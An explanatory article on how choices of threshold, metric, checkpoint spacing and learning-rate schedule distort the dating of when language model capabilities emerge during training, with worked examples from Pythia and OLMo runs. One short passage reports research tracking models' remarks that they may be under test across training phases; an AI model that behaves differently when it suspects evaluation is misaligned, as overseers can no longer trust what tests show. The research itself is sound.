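# Measurement artifacts in dating when a capability emerges during training

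## What it means to date a capability within a training run

A language model acquires its abilities during training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. To date an ability, researchers test copies of the model saved at successive points in training and look for the first one that succeeds. The date they get depends on what the model learned and when, but also on which copies they tested, how they scored the answers, what score they counted as success, and how large the weight updates were at the time. A measurement artifact is a feature of the result that comes from these choices and not from the learning. It can be an apparent jump when the learning was gradual, an apparently gradual improvement when the learning was sudden, or a wrong date.

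### What happens in a training run

Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step the training program gives the model a batch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one tenth the loss would be 2.30. Finally the program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest form,

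new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient,

where the gradient is the slope of the loss and *η* is the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step moves the weights. Practical training methods rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still multiplies the result.

A date for a capability needs a stated clock, the quantity on the horizontal axis. Steps and tokens are the usual clocks; the summed learning rate and the loss itself are alternatives. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight model at the Allen Institute for AI was trained on 4,194,304 tokens at each step of its main training and 5.93 trillion tokens in all, which makes about 1.4 million steps. The 32-billion-weight model was trained on about twice as many tokens per step, so at any given step number it had been trained on about twice as much text.

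A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in the training run. The grid is the set of points at which researchers test checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models often used in this research, has 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Researchers can't observe what happened between checkpoints without training the model again.

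Two training runs with the same settings also develop differently if they have different seeds, the random numbers that fix a run's starting weights and the order of its data. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers (the standard design for language models) that differed only in their seeds. The ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying appeared after 5,650 steps in the earliest run and after 7,400 in the latest. Larger models are usually too expensive to train repeatedly. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) covers three models of about a billion weights, with one seed each. It acknowledges that its findings describe those particular runs, not what the same settings would produce on average.

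### The learning-rate schedule

Trainers usually vary the learning rate according to a schedule set in advance. Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises from zero to its peak, because large updates to a nearly random network can destabilise training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a typical warmup at 1–5% of all steps, though Olmo 3's took only 2,000 steps, or about 0.14% of the main run. Most of the training happens in the high phase that follows. The rate then falls towards zero in the cooldown, also called annealing or decay.

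Two learning-rate schedules are the most common. In a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls from its peak along half a wave, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end, so no boundary separates the high phase from the decline. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model used a variant of this schedule, with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a final rate one tenth as large. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate climbs, stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly. In the paper's tests on a 36-million-parameter model, a decline over 10% of the tokens was long enough, but one over 2.5% was too short.

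The shape of the learning-rate schedule affects comparisons between checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the plateau of a warmup-stable-decay run have the same learning rate but different amounts of training, while two from a cosine run (after warmup) differ in both. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run also isn't equivalent to a finished model with half the training. Hu and colleagues trained models for several lengths and found that, for each length, the lowest loss came from the run whose cosine reached its minimum exactly at the last step. With a constant plateau, the trainer can get around this by starting a decay branch, a short side run that begins from a checkpoint and lowers the learning rate, while the main run continues.

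Training seldom ends with the main phase, pretraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the now common practice of adding a phase with more carefully chosen data and a declining learning rate. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, this midtraining phase used 100 billion tokens. Its learning rate started at about 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, roughly seven times the final pretraining rate, and fell linearly to zero. A further phase used 50 billion tokens of long documents and had its own learning rate decline. Data and learning rate therefore changed at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a new ability to one or the other. Post-training comes last and commonly consists of supervised finetuning on model answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass some check.

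### When, how fast, and whether in stages

Reports about the development of a model tend to merge three claims that need different evidence.

A capability's onset is the point in training at which the capability first meets a stated rule for being present. Performance doesn't have to jump for there to be an onset. If the rule is a score threshold, a score that rises gradually from zero to 100% over the entire run still has an onset where it first crosses that threshold.

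Transition width measures how fast a capability appeared. It is the amount of training over which the score goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise. Knowing the onset precisely does not determine the width. Widely spaced checkpoints can at best give an upper bound on it, because a score that is low at one checkpoint and high at the next may have risen steadily between them or jumped within fifty training steps.

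The broadest claim is that training as a whole went through stages, each with its own kind of learning, with comparatively fast changes between them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this claim about a language model with about 3 million weights. They started from the local learning coefficient rather than test scores, estimating it at successive checkpoints. The coefficient is lower when there are more ways to shift the weights without changing the loss. They drew a boundary wherever its curve briefly went flat, which gave five stages, then looked for matching changes in behaviour and found several. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later built the circuit for copying repeated sequences. Similar divisions appeared with other seeds.

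An abrupt change in one ability does not establish stages in this sense. A single skill can arrive suddenly while everything else improves steadily, and it may barely affect the overall loss. Stages can also begin and end gradually, and Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models. Researchers infer stages from how the model develops, so stages may not line up with the phases of a training schedule, such as pretraining and midtraining, which the trainer plans.

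Developers often date a behaviour to work out which phase of training produced it. Some models, for example, remark in their written reasoning that they may be undergoing a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who tracked such remarks through the checkpoints of Olmo 3. The remarks were negligible throughout pretraining, rose substantially with supervised finetuning, fell with preference tuning and rose again with reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last models would have shown an increase, but not which phases caused it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that in Tülu 3, another open family, quirks introduced by the finetuning data grew or shrank in later phases, with no clear pattern, but generally did not disappear. The phase in which a behaviour is strongest may therefore not be the one that introduced it,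 and a developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know which data to change.

Dates also matter to people who want to intervene during a run. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues that safety researchers should watch for precursors of unwanted behaviour during training and intervene then, instead of repairing the finished model. This plan also depends on how fast the transition happens, because one that starts and finishes between two tests gives no visible warning. In Howe's small models, an internal precursor of copying appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability itself. Any such lead time is the difference between two dates, so an error in either date changes it.

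### Competence, metric, threshold and grid

A simple model helps to locate the errors. Something in the network changes over training, gradually or abruptly. This is the underlying competence, for instance the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. A threshold turns the score into a yes or no, and the grid fixes when anyone looks. With *q*(*t*) for the competence at time *t*, *m* for the metric, *θ* for the threshold and *G* for the grid,

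reported onset = the earliest *t* in *G* at which *m*(*q*(*t*)) ≥ *θ*.

*q* is a property of the model, but the observer chooses the other three, and changing any one of them can change the date even when the learning is the same.

Suppose the probability of the right answer climbs in a straight line from zero at step 15,000 to 100% at step 65,000, and the score is that probability. The transition width is 40,000 steps, so the change is gradual. One observer tests every 5,000 steps, counts 50% as success and reports an onset at step 40,000. Another tests every 20,000 steps and requires 80%. The score reaches 80% at step 55,000, but the next test is at step 60,000, so the second observer reports that date. The threshold accounts for 15,000 steps of the difference between the two dates, and the testing interval accounts for the other 5,000. If the second observer publishes only the verdicts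 (no, no, yes), the steady climb will also look sudden.

Published onset rules have the same parts, though some are combined. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a single prompt with one correct next token. The competence is the probability of that token. One rule serves as both metric and threshold, counting the capability as present once the correct token ranks above every other. The probability this requires varies, since a token with 20% can rank first when the rest is thinly spread, and a token with 45% can rank second if one other token has more. The grid is Pythia's own set of checkpoints, and the date is the midpoint between the first success and the checkpoint before it, so failure at step 4,000 and success at step 5,000 gives an onset of 4,500. On this grid the probability stayed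 very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. That is good evidence of a fast change, but the change could have taken any number of steps up to the spacing of the checkpoints.

The learning-rate schedule can affect the score in two ways. It can change the competence itself, because the learning rate affects what the model learns and how soon, or it can change only how much of an existing competence shows in the score, since scores often improve when the rate comes down. To include the second effect, we write the score as *m*(*q*(*t*), *η*(*t*)), where the current learning rate *η*(*t*) affects the score directly, in addition to any effect past rates had on the competence *q*. The two effects are hard to tell apart in a table of results. *How2Everything* (2026) scores successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on writing instructions for everyday procedures.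 The 7-billion-weight version went from 7.66 at step 371,000 to 10.43 at the end of pretraining, more than half a million steps later, and then to 22.29 after midtraining. New data may have taught it the skill during midtraining, the cooldown may have brought out a skill it already had, or both may have contributed.

### Emergence across model sizes and within one run

The word "emergence" entered this field as a term for changes across model scale rather than over a single training run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) used it for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. Its curves plot scores against training computation, and each point is a separate model. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero until about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion weights), while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ (68 billion).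 The paper cautions that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and may fall with better data, for example. The long dispute over whether such jumps are real or products of the metric developed around curves of this kind, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews it.

Within one training run, the number of weights stays constant and training time varies. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so the points on the curve are not independent models. They are also unfinished models at different points in a training schedule, whereas a curve over model size normally compares models at the end of theirs. Results from one kind of curve may not apply to the other, since an ability can appear abruptly as models grow but gradually within each run, or the reverse. Howe calls forecasts across model size "orthogonal" to forecasts along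 a run.

Baherwani and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. On a task of repeating an earlier pattern, onsets were scattered across the training run, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but some runs of the smaller models had not succeeded when training stopped. The onset for those runs is censored, meaning that the ability might have appeared after the last step or might never have appeared. A chart of final scores against model size shows these runs as lacking the ability, so part of the apparent effect of size may be due to when training stopped.

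## Decide in advance what will count as the onset

Researchers use several rules to turn a learning curve into a date, and the rules disagree even when the curve is perfectly smooth. Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question. Its accuracy starts at 25%, the level of pure guessing, and rises along an S-shaped logistic curve to 85%:

accuracy(*t*) = 25% + 60% / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 100)/10)),

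where *t* is the amount of training in billions of tokens. The rise has its midpoint at 100 billion tokens and a scale of 10 billion, which makes the transition width about 44 billion. A threshold of 30% puts the onset at about 76 billion tokens, 50% puts it at 97 billion and 80% at 124 billion. The earliest and latest dates are 48 billion tokens apart, which is more than the transition width. Testing more checkpoints or using more questions wouldn't bring them together, because the thresholds mark different points on the same curve.

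Other kinds of rule give further dates for this curve:

| Rule | Onset (billion tokens) | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing of a fixed level (here 50%) | 97 | The score has little noise and doesn't fall back |
| Fixed level held over several checkpoints | 97 at the earliest | Checkpoints are close together compared with the rise |
| Half of the run's own maximum (42.5%) | 91 | The maximum is reliable and comparable between runs |
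| Midpoint of a fitted S-curve | 100 | The score makes a single rise of roughly the assumed shape |
| Change point (here the sharpest upward bend) | 87 | The curve has one clear bend |

### Fixed and relative levels

The simplest rule is to date the onset to the first time a measurement crosses a fixed level. Baherwani and colleagues dated a capability to the point where the correct token first ranked above every other, and they found that point by binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half had to contain the change, and kept halving until they found it. This takes at most eight tests for Pythia's 154 checkpoints, but it works only if a model that gains the ability keeps it. The researchers checked that this was true for their tasks. If a model gained an ability, lost it and gained it again, the search could end at either gain.

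A fixed threshold also has to be higher than the scores chance could produce, and those may differ between models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) dates the appearance of induction heads, the components that let a model continue a repeated sequence by copying. It scores a component by the share of its attention that goes to the token it would need to copy. When the context is short, a component can score high by chance. In simulations of random attention, a score had to reach 0.72 to be above chance at the 1% level when the context was four tokens long, but only 0.16 when it was sixteen. A single threshold for both lengths would be too low for the shorter context or too high for the longer one.

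Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints protects against a single lucky result. The rule must also specify which of those checkpoints supplies the date. If checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart and three successes are required, the first and last success are 40 billion tokens apart. The requirement can also delay the date. A model whose true accuracy equals the threshold passes each test about half the time, and would pass three independent tests in a row only about one time in eight. An ability that appears just before training ends can't meet the rule.

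A relative rule dates the onset to when the score reached some fraction of the run's own maximum. This lets researchers date an ability in models that end at very different levels, but the meaning of the date then varies with the model. Suppose a weak model never gets above 30% on the four-choice test. Half of its maximum is 15%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model meets the rule before training begins. Measuring the fraction from chance level avoids this problem, but a rise from 25% to 30% would still get a date as if it were real mastery. A single unusually high score can also shift the maximum, and with it the date. Howe abandoned a half-of-maximum rule after outliers had broken it twice. Nobody knows the maximum until the run is over, and further training may change it.

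### Fitted curves and change points

Fitting a curve to all the checkpoints makes the date depend less on any one of them. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted S-curves to the accuracy of small networks and took the midpoint as the time of the jump. They point out that a bad fit suggests the assumed shape was wrong. However, the fit needs data from both ends of the rise. If training stops while accuracy is still climbing, the midpoint is uncertain because it depends on where the curve would have levelled off.

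Change-point rules locate the bend in a curve, so they date the beginning of a rise instead of its middle. The study of induction heads fits three straight segments, for an initial flat stretch, a rise and a plateau, and dates the onset to the point where the first two meet. This procedure returns such a point for any curve, even a steady climb with no flat stretch, so researchers have to check that the three segments describe the data.

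Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a rule that approximates the point of greatest acceleration. For a score *f* and a chosen distance Δ, the onset is the *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

that is, the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the previous Δ steps. This rule needs no threshold, but it does need a value for Δ. On the example curve, a very small Δ puts the onset at about 87 billion tokens, and a Δ of 40 billion puts it at about 75 billion. A small Δ is also more sensitive to noise, because it compares scores that lie close together and may differ mainly by luck.

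### The threshold can reverse an order

Researchers often care more about which of two capabilities emerged first than about when either one did. If the two learning curves had the same shape and differed only in timing, any threshold would give the same order. But curves that rise at different speeds can cross, and then the order depends on the threshold.

Suppose capability A has its midpoint at 100 billion tokens and a scale of 10 billion, while capability B has its midpoint at 95 billion and a scale of 25 billion. B rises more slowly but reaches 10% of its total rise first, at 40 billion tokens against 78 billion for A. A reaches 90% first, at 122 billion against 150 billion for B. The order reverses at about 58% of the rise. An observer using a low threshold could conclude that A builds on B, while one using a high threshold could conclude from the same data that B builds on A.

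Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested how much the choice of rule affects the order in which capabilities appear to emerge. They dated the onset of 91 simple tasks, such as copying, forming plurals and translating words, in models from four families. They then compared the order between pairs of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation across 36 pairs was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, and 0.79 with 80% accuracy held for three checkpoints. It fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's best score on the task, and to 0.50 at 80% of the best score. For one pair of models, the half-of-best rule gave a correlation of only 0.09.

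Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds do worse because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. That is plausible, but how they ranked failures may also have contributed. They tied all the tasks a model never mastered for last place, so if two models fail the same hard tasks, their rankings match on those tasks even though neither model learned them. The finding that models learn in a similar order therefore holds for fixed accuracy levels, and partly reflects which tasks are hard. The drop from 0.86 to 0.79 is also hard to attribute, because the accuracy level and the required number of checkpoints changed together. An 80% threshold without the three-checkpoint requirement gave 0.81 on a slightly larger set of models, which suggests that the requirement made little difference.

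The study also compared combined tasks, such as putting a word into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, with their components. The combined task emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, and before at least one of them in the other 22. In some of those 22 cases, the model may not have needed the component skill. In others, the order might change with a different threshold, as it does for A and B.

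### Noise makes first crossings early

A model that guesses on 200 four-choice questions gets 50 right on average, but it scores 30% or more (at least 60 right) about 6.2% of the time. Now suppose a researcher tests 50 checkpoints of a model that has learned nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 30% is

1 − (1 − 0.062)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.96.

A first-crossing rule with a 30% threshold would therefore almost always report an onset for an ability that doesn't exist. Half the time, the false onset would fall within the first eleven checkpoints.

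The same thing happens when the ability is real but arrives late. A score that is low by chance can delay the crossing a little, but a score that is high by chance at any checkpoint before the true onset can make the date too early. Testing checkpoints at closer intervals therefore makes this bias worse unless the rule changes too.

Requiring two successive crossings cuts the chance of a false onset in 50 tests from 96% to about 16%, and requiring three cuts it to about 1%. Raising the threshold from 30% to 35% also helps, because a guessing model reaches 35% on the 200 questions only about 0.1% of the time, which makes a false onset over 50 checkpoints about 5% likely. On the example curve, the higher threshold delays the onset from 76 to 84 billion tokens, but the small delay is worth accepting for a date that probably isn't due to chance.

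These figures assume that luck at one checkpoint is independent of luck at the next. But researchers usually test every checkpoint on the same 200 questions, and neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. A model that lacks the capability may still pick option C, or the longest answer, more often than other options. If that bias happens to favour the correct answers, the model will score above chance at one checkpoint and probably at the next.

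Suppose a lucky score has a 50% chance of repeating at the next checkpoint. If the average rate of lucky scores is still 6.2%, the chance of at least one false crossing in 50 tests falls to about 82%, because lucky scores now come in clusters. But the chance of two in a row rises from 16% to more than half, so requiring two in a row gives much less protection than it would if the scores were independent. A better check is to test the checkpoints around a suspected onset on new questions, with the answer options in a new order. Researchers can also estimate the real rate of false onsets by applying the whole rule to checkpoints from a model that can't have the ability.

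### Ages of acquisition for words

Research on word learning in language models has had to deal with most of these problems. Its onset rule comes from research on children, which defines a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children produce it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted the rule to four models and 611 words from a standard list used with children. At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's surprisal, which is the loss on that word in bits (−log₂ *p*), averaged over up to 512 occurrences. They then fitted an S-curve and defined the age of acquisition as the training step at which the curve was halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word.

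A halfway threshold can count a word as acquired when the model still hardly ever predicts it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess has a surprisal of 15.6 bits. If the model's lowest surprisal for a word is 4 bits, a probability of 1 in 16, the halfway point is 9.8 bits, a probability of about 1 in 900.

An S-curve can also be the wrong shape for the data. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that word-learning curves tend to pause partway, at about the surprisal a model would have if it knew only how common each word is. A single S-curve can't fit this pause, so the study used a double one. Variants of the rule are still in use. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026), which tests how well models predict words for actions and objects from visual scenes, fits curves over the logarithm of the training step and dates each word by when it crosses a threshold.

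In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked learning curves for one million individual tokens, each in a particular context, across five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model, with 222 checkpoints per run. Many of the curves went up as well as down, so the researchers fitted each one with a flexible curve of 25 smoothed segments, which doesn't presuppose a single rise or fall. They counted a token as learned when its fitted curve first passed halfway between chance and the curve's own minimum.

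Since a first passage doesn't register later losses, the researchers measured forgetting separately, by adding up every increase in surprisal along the fitted curve. Much of this forgetting wasn't noise, because similar peaks and dips appeared at similar times in runs with different seeds. Of 269 tokens that were among the most forgotten but also among the best predicted at the end, 92% had a jump in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. For such a token, the first passage, the last passage and the time of the relapse are all legitimate dates, depending on the question. Surprisal can also rise because the model has correctly learned that other words are more likely in that place, so an increase doesn't always mean that the model got worse.

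Chang and colleagues also found that the model never learned some of the tokens with very early dates. They examined 122 tokens that were among the earliest 1% by age of acquisition and among the least predictable from the four tokens before them. Of these, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. This can happen because the threshold is relative. If chance is 15.6 bits and the model's best is 15.0, the halfway point is 15.3, and a slight drift early in training is enough to reach it. The researchers think such cases produced an odd result in their data, where less predictable tokens seemed to be learned slightly earlier. Requiring a minimum improvement before assigning a date would exclude such tokens.

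Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, gave up thresholds for a related reason. Four of their nine measures of word knowledge didn't move steadily in one direction, so they counted a word as learned once its curve had settled, meaning that its value had become close to those at neighbouring points. This rule can handle curves that rise and fall, but it dates the end of the change, not its beginning. Some curves never settled, so they were hard to date.

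### What to fix beforehand and what to report

Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the curves can choose the date and, in a case like A and B, which capability came first. Researchers should therefore write down the rule before the tests begin. It should specify the score, the level, the clock, how many successive checkpoints must pass, and which of them supplies the date. The level should be high enough to make a false onset unlikely over the planned number of tests. For a fitted curve, the rule should also specify the shape, whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and how bad a fit must be for the run to get no date. Runs that never qualify should stay in the results as "not by the end of training".

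The rule must also cover scores that rise and then fall again. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used checkpoints from before a transition in networks that grok, meaning that they begin to handle unseen examples long after fitting their training examples. Test accuracy in these runs dropped below 95% again long after the transition. The study therefore took only checkpoints from before accuracy first reached 95%, since a rule based on current accuracy would have counted some late checkpoints as early ones. It fixed this selection rule before training the runs for its main analysis. If researchers don't know a sensible level in advance, they can use a pilot run to choose one, as long as the published dates come from other runs. With only one run, they can set the level using half of the questions and find the date using the rest.

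Even a rule fixed in advance is one choice among several, so a report should give the dates at other thresholds alongside the main one. For the example curve, the dates are 76, 97 and 124 billion tokens at 30%, 50% and 80%. A claim about order should include the range of thresholds over which it holds: A precedes B only above about 58% of the rise.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) uses three thresholds to check a conclusion that rests on many onset dates. The paper tests whether a model that has learned a fact in one question format can also use it in other formats that it has mastered. In the main analysis, a fact counted as learned once the chance-adjusted probability of the right answer averaged more than 0.6. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, the fact failed to appear on time in the other format in 47.9% of cases. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8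 gave 50.9% and 49.2%, so the threshold made little difference for this model. For the 32-billion-weight model, the rate was 50.3% at the main threshold, 44.7% at 0.4 and 33.5% at 0.8. But only about two thirds as many cases qualified for the test at 0.8, so the lower rate could come from the stricter threshold or from the change in which cases remained. Repeating the comparison on the cases that qualify at every threshold would separate these two effects.

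## Choose the checkpoints and state what their spacing can resolve

Even with a fixed rule, an onset date can be no more exact than the spacing of the tested checkpoints. If a capability is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, it emerged somewhere between the two (interval censoring). If it is already present at the first checkpoint, it emerged at some unknown earlier time (left censoring). If it is still absent at the last checkpoint, it may emerge later or never (right censoring).

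All three occur in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, from 21 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Each prompt contained either two labels used twice each or four labels used once each. The model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint, so that ability emerged before 21 billion tokens. On prompts without repeats, where it was supposed to withhold a label, the model gave one in 60% of cases at 315 billion tokens and 13% at 839 billion, so withholding began between those two checkpoints. The model failed a harder retrieval task at every checkpoint, and it is unknown whether more training would have helped.

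The 7-billion-weight version could already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint, at 42 billion tokens, so it learned to withhold earlier than the smaller model did. Its checkpoints can't show whether it learned to copy before it learned to withhold. Only the smaller model provides evidence for that order.

A missing date can also mean that there was no event. *Child development with the D-score* reproduces a table of the ages at which 21 babies reached the stages of walking. Five have no age for stepping because they were already stepping when the observations began. Two others have no age for standing because they skipped it and went straight to walking with help. A table of onsets needs different entries for stages that began before the observations and stages that were skipped. The observer visited only every week or two and could have missed a very brief phase of standing.

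### When testing starts too late

Left censoring is easy to overlook when testing starts at the boundary of a training phase. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with written reasoning. Partway through this training, the model began to break off its solutions and reconsider earlier steps. Testing only checkpoints from this phase would date the behaviour to reinforcement learning. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) reports the same kind of self-reflection in base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, including the one DeepSeek started from. The behaviour therefore began before reinforcement learning, which may have made it more frequent or more useful.

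Researchers can check for this by testing the model that enters the phase, using the same questions and scoring, and going further back if it passes. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, looked for reflection in the pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2. Their earliest checkpoint for the 7-billion-weight model was at 38 billion tokens. The checkpoints were about 40 billion tokens apart up to 391 billion tokens, but from 785 billion onwards they were about 390 billion apart. The date of a late onset would therefore be about ten times as uncertain as that of an early one.

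Sometimes the earlier checkpoints aren't available. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows how internal representations of character traits develop in two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. OLMo 3 has published checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens, and Apertus about every 210 billion. Of the 17 OLMo checkpoints in the study, 11 come no later than the first Apertus checkpoint. If a trait is present at the first checkpoint of both models, it emerged by 4.2 billion tokens in OLMo and by 210 billion in Apertus, which doesn't show which model learned it sooner.

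### What a jump between neighbouring checkpoints shows

If a score rises by *d* points between two neighbouring checkpoints *g* tokens apart, its average slope over the gap is *d*/*g*, so at some moment it must have been rising at least that fast. The two checkpoints put no upper limit on the slope. A score that goes from 0% to 100% across a gap of 1,000 steps may have a transition width of 800 steps if the climb was steady, or about one step if it was abrupt.

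The bounds on the width follow from where the score crosses 10% and 90% of its total rise. For a score that only goes up, let *a*₁ be the last checkpoint below the 10% level and *b*₁ the first checkpoint at or above it. Let *a*₂ and *b*₂ be the corresponding checkpoints for the 90% level. Then

*a*₂ − *b*₁ ≤ transition width ≤ *b*₂ − *a*₁,

with zero as the lower bound if *a*₂ − *b*₁ is negative. With equal gaps of length *g* and *n* checkpoints inside the rise, the width is between (*n* − 1)*g* and (*n* + 1)*g*. If there is no checkpoint inside the rise, or only one, the lower bound is zero and the change could have been instantaneous. Two checkpoints inside it are enough to rule that out. Four put the width between three and five gaps, which is accurate to about 25%.

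The table applies this to Pythia, which used about 2.1 million tokens per step. The last column gives the width beyond which a rise must contain at least two checkpoints and so is certain to appear gradual.

| Start of the rise | Gap to the next checkpoint | Width that is certain to show as gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Just after step 16 | 16 steps (34 million tokens) | 48 steps (101 million tokens) |
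| Just after step 128 | 128 steps (268 million) | 384 steps (805 million) |
| Just after step 512 | 488 steps (1.0 billion) | 1,488 steps (3.1 billion) |
| Just after step 1,000 or any later checkpoint | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion) | 2,000 steps (4.2 billion) |

Some narrower rises will contain two checkpoints by chance. To measure a rise's width to within about 25%, the rise must span at least four gaps between checkpoints, which is 8.4 billion tokens in the later part of the run. Pythia's checkpoints are closest together at the start when the gaps are measured in tokens, but closest at the end when they are measured as a fraction of the training so far. The gap from step 1,000 to step 2,000 doubles the amount of training, while the last gap adds only 0.7%.

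### Doubling grids and logarithmic axes

Researchers often test only some of the published checkpoints, and many double the step number from one checkpoint to the next. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) does this for much of the OLMo 3 run, from step 1,000 to step 1,024,000, with extra checkpoints near the end. Ten doublings cover a thousandfold range of training with few tests. But the gap between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000 contains about 2.1 trillion tokens, or 36% of the main training run, and any change that starts and finishes within it will look like a single jump. For Pythia, the same study mostly used every tenth published checkpoint, which widens the gaps from 2.1 billion tokens to 21 billion.

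A logarithmic axis makes late changes look steep even if the checkpoints are close together. The distance between two points *t*₁ and *t*₂ on this axis is log₂(*t*₂/*t*₁) doublings. A rise in score between 10 and 20 billion tokens spans one doubling, whereas the same rise between 995 and 1,005 billion spans only 0.014, so it looks about 70 times as steep. Plotting the scores against tokens on a linear axis removes this effect, but it can't recover what happened between widely spaced checkpoints.

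Which spacing is better depends on the purpose. A doubling grid dates every onset to within a factor of two, which may be enough to compare abilities whose onsets differ by a factor of a hundred. But it is a poor basis for claims about how abrupt a late change was.

### Attention sinks in OLMo 1B

A transformer's attention heads determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Some heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu counted the heads that gave the first token at least 30 times a baseline level of attention. In OLMo 1B, these made up 7.4% of heads after 117 billion training tokens and 70.3% after 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the study. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with gradual ramps in Pythia 1B and OLMoE, which sends each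 token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

The gap between the two OLMo checkpoints is 147 billion tokens, or 70,000 steps. The whole jump could have happened within a few steps, or the share could have climbed steadily at 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. The transition width is even less certain. The share eventually levelled off at 80.9%, so 90% of the total rise corresponds to a share of 72.8%, which the model hadn't reached at 264 billion tokens. The next share Xu gives is for 1,350 billion tokens, so the width could be anything from almost nothing to about 1.2 trillion tokens.

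The contrast with the other two models also depends on how training time is measured. The table shows the average rate of increase over one part of each run. For Pythia, the share of heads at 21 billion tokens is 29.7% (38 of 128), which we get by adding up Xu's layer-by-layer counts.

| Model | Stretch (billion tokens) | Share of sink heads | Points per billion tokens | Points per doubling of training |
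|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 to 21 | 10.9% to 29.7% | 1.28 | 11 |
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 | 54 |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 | 16 |

OLMo's rise is by far the steepest per doubling but the slowest of the three per token. Pythia's "gradual" rise is three times as fast per token. These rates are averages, so OLMo may have risen much faster at some point between checkpoints, but Xu's data don't establish that it did, or that its change was more abrupt per token than the others.

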